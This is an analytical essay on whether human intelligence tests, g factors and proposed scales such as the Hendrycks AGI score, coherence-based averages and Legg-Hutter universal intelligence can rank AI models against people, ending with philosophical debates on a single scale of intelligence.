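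AI models can score far higher on one part of a human intelligence test than on another. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), clinical psychologists scored six models, most of them released in 2024, on parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on working memory and 50 on perceptual reasoning, which uses picture puzzles. The average of those two scores is 100, the same as the human average. Five of the six models scored below 60 on perceptual reasoning, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.

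A machine with an uneven profile might really be excellent at one ability and poor at the other, so the unevenness alone does not violate measurement invariance. But the same study also shows that the format of a question can matter as much as its content. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra problems about balancing scales in both words and pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words but only 28% in pictures, so a test that used only the pictures would have underestimated its ability in algebra.

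The researchers attribute such gaps to fundamental limits in how models are built, but their newest results cast doubt on this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of the problems in both versions. It also solved 80% of the problems that involved completing a visual pattern, compared with 29% for the earliest model they tested.

### Whether human tests keep their structure in language models

Most direct tests of invariance have used personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. One item is about whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness, the trait it should measure, was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 for GPT-4. The trait therefore accounted for 36% of the variance in people's answers but only 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to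 drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time.

The result shows that the human scoring does not suit these answers, but the comparison is uneven because the human loadings describe differences between people and the GPT-4 loadings describe differences between runs of one model. The hundred days of testing in Berlin showed that even in humans, differences between people have a different structure from one person's variation over time, so one person who took the questionnaire 100 times might also fail to reproduce the human loadings.

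Another failure affects the intercepts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, even when two statements had opposite meanings. This tendency shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the rating scale.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four models a questionnaire about whether online product recommendations are useful and easy to use. The answers generally met the usual standards of validity, although one older model, LLaMA-2, failed one of them. However, each question was presented with the model's earlier answers, the first of which was random, so a model could have produced much of the expected structure just by keeping its answers consistent.

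*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that used information about particular people to answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. In several conditions, the items grouped in the same way as in human answers. In others, they did so only after the researchers removed a few items. This matching pattern is called configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance. Here it concerns how well a model imitates people rather than the model's own traits.

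There is less evidence on abilities. Hou and colleagues compared correlations among five tasks in their models with those in 345 people. Two tasks measured working memory and three measured control of attention. Among people, correlations were .16 higher between tasks of the same kind than between tasks of different kinds, while among models they were .02 lower. This gap of .18 may not reflect a real difference in structure, because its margin of error, −.10 to .37, includes zero. In a separate human sample, digit span correlated only .06 with the Stroop task, in which people name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The correlation among models was reliably higher, at .44.

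The researchers did not give people the text versions, so some of these differences may come from the changes to the tasks. In the usual Stroop task, for example, a word appears in coloured ink, but the models received a written label for the colour. When the word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra interference was much smaller and no longer statistically reliable. A test might therefore be closer to invariant for some models than for others.

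Ilić and Gignac found that human groupings of abilities did not transfer well to language models. Haznitrama and colleagues found a large general factor among models, but this does not show that a test measures the same ability in models and humans, because two groups can each have a general factor even when the loadings and intercepts differ between them.

Invariance can fail even when all the test-takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared questions in English with the same questions in other languages, after allowing for overall differences in difficulty. On average, 48% of the questions in a school mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, were relatively easier or harder in the other language. Across all questions, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance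 of a correct answer.

### A claimed proof of incompatibility

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that human frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with language models. It presents a theorem that the general factor in language models depends on correlations in the training data, the model's design, its sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and how it divides text into pieces. It adds that these have nothing in common with human g.

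Reddy asserts this theorem without proving it, and does not specify the function that combines the four influences or state any assumptions about human g. Listing what influences models' scores cannot show that entirely different things influence people's scores. Both sets of scores could depend, for example, on how much relevant material the test-taker has learned.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports that accuracy on acquired knowledge approached zero when answers had to match the expected wording exactly, but also that every model scored 100% on this measure. The results section also gives 100%, yet another AI model, acting as judge, marked only 25% to 62% of the answers correct. Any competent judge should accept an answer that matches the expected one exactly, so a scoring error is a more likely explanation than a paradox. Two ways of calculating IQ also gave Gemini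 2.5 Flash scores of 121.4 and 80.7.

Reddy calculates that the chance of eight models all getting 50 questions right is about 10⁻¹²⁰, and treats this as evidence against the whole framework. The calculation assumes that the models guessed between two equally likely answers each time. Models that knew the answers would all get them right, so the result would not be improbable. The paper does not establish that human ability categories fail to fit language models, although that may still turn out to be true.

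### Whether people and machines find the same questions hard

Defenders of shared tests can reply that people and machines may make similar errors even if they work differently inside. If difficulty is well measured, most models should miss the same questions that most people miss. A strong correlation between how often people and models miss each question would suggest that the test depends on something common to both.

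The evidence that one test can measure the same ability in humans and machines is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which models preserved much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), ten models judged the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national school-leaving examination. They recovered a useful part of the ranking but misjudged the overall level and spread of difficulty. These judgments are only indirect support, because a model, like a teacher, may be able to predict which questions pupils will get wrong without finding those questions hard.

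Comparisons based on models' own answers give weaker evidence that the same questions are hard for humans and models. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of .34 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and the problems' difficulty for 35 models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation in most data sets between a question's difficulty for models and human-based measures of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps it needs.

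Defenders could object that these are crude measures of human difficulty. This objection is reasonable in principle but does not yet have strong support. If the ratings had a reliability of .5 and the models' difficulties a reliability of .8, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation from .34 to .34/√(.5 × .8) = .54. But *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used real test-takers' results, which measure human difficulty much better, and still found low correlations.

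A better way to check whether a test measures the same ability in people and machines is to fit one model to both groups' answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Gor and colleagues that did this for 155 people and about 70 AI systems, using a model that allows for several skills instead of one. Researchers can then look for questions that are equally difficult for people and machines of the same estimated ability, and use those questions to put both groups on the same scale.

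Even a perfect correlation between the two sets of difficulties would establish less than scalar invariance. Suppose that

difficulty for machines = c + k × difficulty for people

Suppose each question's difficulty for machines equals c plus k times its difficulty for humans. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties is then 1 for any value of c and any positive k. If k is .5, the gap between an easy and a hard question is half as large for machines, so the same gain in ability would change the two groups' scores by different amounts. A perfect correlation therefore shows that the order of difficulty is the same in both groups, but not that the gaps between questions are the same size. To establish something like metric invariance, researchers would have to show that k is 1 and that each question separates strong from weak performers equally well in both groups.

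If every question is easier for machines by the same amount, c, the machines may have more ability, or they may have an advantage unrelated to ability, such as being able to reread the question without effort. Both explanations predict the same answers, so researchers can separate them only by changing the conditions, for instance by letting people keep the material in front of them too, or by writing new questions that no model could have seen.

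If an arithmetic test passed all these checks, that would justify comparing people and machines on arithmetic. Comparing them on g would also require the loadings and intercepts of many different tests to match across the two groups, and none of these studies has shown that for any battery of ability tests.

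## Ranking minds without relying on the human factor

Nobody has shown that a g score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Some comparisons need no scale, but a scale that covers both machines and people needs a basis other than g. Researchers have tried combining separate abilities using weights they choose, measuring how hard a task a system can do, and averaging its success over every possible environment.

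### Dominance between profiles

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Checking this requires no weights or common units, because it doesn't involve adding scores for different abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models out of 10 on each of ten abilities.

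| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so it would have the higher total under any set of positive weights.

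Dominance leaves most pairs unordered when the list of abilities is long. If ten abilities are unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems scores higher than the other on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Positive correlations raise this chance. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities correlates .50, not far from the figure for human test batteries, the chance for n abilities is 2/(n + 1), or 18% for ten. Even among people, then, dominance on ten tests would leave about four pairs in five unordered.

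Leading AI models can be unordered too. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but it scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed. Neither model dominates the other on a list of tests that includes this exam and any test on which Astra leads.

### How weights change the order

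To rank an unordered pair, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. The table shows three imaginary systems.

| | Reasoning | Memory | Average with equal weights | Average if reasoning counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 |
| System B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 |
| System C | 55 | 35 | 45 | 49 |

A ranks above B when reasoning gets more than 4/7 (about 57%) of the total weight. C ranks last whatever the weights, because A and B both dominate it. If two systems have different profiles and neither dominates the other, changing the weights can reverse their order.

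Changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights. If the memory test ran from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, memory would count twice as much in a simple total. Factor analysis calculates the weights instead of leaving someone to choose them, but it does so from the way scores vary in one population, which does not show how much each ability matters in a mind outside that population.

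### A score built from ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones. The main advantage is that psychologists drew up the list for other reasons, long before anyone argued about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. The same paper distinguishes the model's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

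Hendrycks and colleagues weight each ability at 10% of the total to reward breadth. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that some failures matter more than others. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories gets nine points for the pair, the same as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent.

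GPT-5's abilities are so uneven that its total score depends heavily on how they are weighted. It would score 0% if only memory storage counted and 100% if only mathematics did. Even if every ability had to count for at least 5% of the total, its score could range from 28.5% to 78.5%. Under any positive weights, a score of 100% requires full marks on every ability, so the choice of weights affects how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it meets the definition.

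The choice of abilities affects both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly leave out. The other half is the average score for four kinds of reasoning, and each domain is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A chatbot with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing and movement would get 0.5, while a robot with half marks for reasoning and full marks for sensing and movement would get 0.75.

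The method of averaging matters as well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets great strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), and at −1 it is the harmonic mean.

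| Scores on two abilities | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 20 | 55 | 42 | 33 |

The uneven system scores higher on the ordinary average but lower on the other two. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 necessarily stays ahead because it dominates GPT-4.

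The idea that a mind needs some minimum of every ability is plausible, but the new numbers are no less arbitrary than the old. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. He also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on a hard reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile.

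### Scales anchored in human difficulty

Another way to avoid arbitrary units is to define them by how many people can do a task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a group that includes the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, propose this for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

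where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. A system's level on each ability depends on the difficulty of the questions it can answer. Unlike an IQ, it does not depend on how the ability correlates with others.

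Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers estimated p. They gave language models results from school assessments, reasoning tests and UK Biobank, and asked them to predict how the whole world would have done. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On one set of reasoning questions, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, and the predictions correlated above .92 with the true success rates.

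The method did much worse on an international test of school mathematics and science, where errors averaged 12 to 16 points and correlations were around .5 to .7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated about .83 with the full sample's, so the language models made the ranking of the questions less accurate on this test. Predicting the whole world's results from such samples is harder still, and the researchers had no true figures to check those predictions against.

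The same level also represented different degrees of difficulty on different scales. Other language models had already rated how much of each ability a question demanded, using written criteria that assumed a base of 10. The estimated success rates implied a base of about 32 for the volume of material in a question, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. Only about one person in 33,000 would therefore answer a level-3 question correctly if its difficulty lay in volume, compared with one in 125 if it lay in knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so a higher rating hardly made a question harder for people.

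If better data fixed these problems, the scales would make abilities comparable only by how rare a given level is among people. They still would not produce a single ranking, because rarity does not measure importance. A system at level 4 in attention and level 2 in knowledge would rank neither above nor below one with those levels reversed. The size of the human population also limits the scales. With a base of 10, a question that only one of about 8 billion people could answer is at level 9.9, so the definition cannot separate two machines that both solve problems no living person can.

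### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that owed nothing to human populations or human tests. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

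where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add 2, but with 58 under a more complicated formula that fits the first four numbers equally well. A test that counts 10 as correct rewards people for assuming the simpler rule.

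The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude agent that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers an earlier step scores higher still. Legg and Hutter conclude that the measure allows direct comparisons "on a single scale". They do not assume that people would score near the top, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

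Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of programs instead, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a practical test based on the measure. A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Suppose there were only two environments:

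| | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 | .9 | .1 |
| Environment 2 | 1/64 | 1/8 | .1 | .9 |

A scores .114 and B scores .027 on machine 1, and the scores are swapped on machine 2. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

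In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how large the effect can be. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They describe an environment that never gives any reward if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and always gives the maximum reward after any other first action. On another machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most .01, while an agent that begins differently scores at least .99. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the highest possible as one likes.

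Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their main proofs unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural machine. One attempt to derive a unique set of weights from how easily machines can simulate one another failed because no such set exists. The proofs show that the formula cannot rank agents until someone has chosen a machine and defended the choice, though they do not show that every reasonable machine would give a different ranking.

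Critics also question the preference for simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments whose programs need 100 bits or fewer, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple ones more weight. Simplicity is a good guide when choosing between explanations, but that does not mean success in a simple world shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one.

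Dominance cannot replace the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation and then rewards one action forever and punishes the other. GPT-5 can dominate GPT-4 on ten abilities only because the list leaves out environments that punish correct answers. Any ranking of minds therefore depends on a judgment about which environments matter.

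### Which claims need a single dimension

When people say that a machine is smarter than a human, they may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it requires | Whether it needs a single dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The machine beats people on every listed task | A list of tasks and a score on each | No |
| The machine is more capable for a stated purpose | Weights that suit the purpose | No, although the weights produce a single number |
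| The machine stands higher on intelligence itself | One property, or one uniquely justified set of weights, that orders all minds | Yes |

A claim about performance on listed tasks does not require measurement invariance, because it does not concern the ability behind that performance. For example, a calculator is better than people at long division whether or not it works the way they do.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluations need nothing beyond performance. They define a model's generality as its average success over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. They do not assume that the tasks share a cause, and they point out that models with high scores on a benchmark meant to test intelligence are not always the ones people prefer to use. Their definition works well for a stated purpose, but a hospital and a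 software company would expect different tasks and could rank the same two models in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### The dispute over a single scale

Much of the philosophical argument about superhuman AI moves between these claims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is close to dominance over a list. But he also draws a line that places an unintelligent person and a genius almost side by side, with room for machines far beyond both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), writing that people mistake the "village idiot" and Einstein for opposite ends of the scale of minds.

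The best argument for such a scale is that people can do far more than solve the problems their ancestors faced. Yudkowsky notes in another 2008 essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, that bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. People went to the Moon although evolution never selected them for space travel. If one kind of improvement in a brain brought gains in so many unrelated fields, it seems natural to say that people have more of something than chimpanzees do.

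Yudkowsky also proposed measuring optimisation in bits. A system exerts 10 bits if only one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible outcomes is at least as good, by its own preferences, as the one it achieves. This allows comparisons between very different systems, but the number of bits depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. A chess program may also exert many bits at chess and none at cooking, so an overall score again requires weighting the tasks. The gap between people and chimpanzees is real, but a large advantage on most tasks that matter to people, or the partial orderings of primate species, would explain it as well as a single dimension of intelligence would.

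In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly rejects ranking minds on a single scale. He says this treats intelligence like loudness, which a single number in decibels can measure. In his view, each species has its own mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

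Kelly's examples are good evidence against a complete ranking of minds, but his conclusion goes too far. A machine that beat people at every task on a long list would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, even if intelligence had a hundred dimensions. The number of dimensions also does not limit how capable a machine can become in each one.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun raised a related objection in a December 2025 podcast interview, saying that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media later that month that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains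 and large AI models are general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words and that what a brain can do efficiently matters more than what it could do with unlimited resources. In support, he noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting its signals into two classes, and a brain's connections can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

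LeCun and Hassabis each have a point, but neither argument settles whether minds can be measured on a single scale. LeCun's calculation shows that every physical system is specialised, much as Leike and Hutter's proof shows that no agent is best everywhere. But nearly all of the rules in LeCun's calculation have no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them. Hassabis's standard cannot rank the systems that meet it, since a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable.

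The philosopher David Chalmers had already argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that one of the most important predictions about AI, an intelligence explosion, does not need a single scale of intelligence. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. This seems to assume that intelligence is one quantity that rises at each step, but Chalmers needs only some capacity, which he calls G (unrelated to the G of animal research), that meets two conditions. An increase in G must bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G, and people must be able to build a system with more G than they have. If other abilities that people care about rise with G, those abilities will explode too, unless something prevents it.

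G could be as narrow as skill at designing AI systems. It needs its own scale, but that scale does not have to rank squirrels, calculators and people. The argument then depends on whether the gains are sustained. If each system can design a successor with 10% more G, ten generations multiply G by about 2.6, and growth continues. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, G levels off about 21% above its starting point. Experiments on how well AI systems improve their successors could distinguish these cases, whether or not intelligence has a single dimension.
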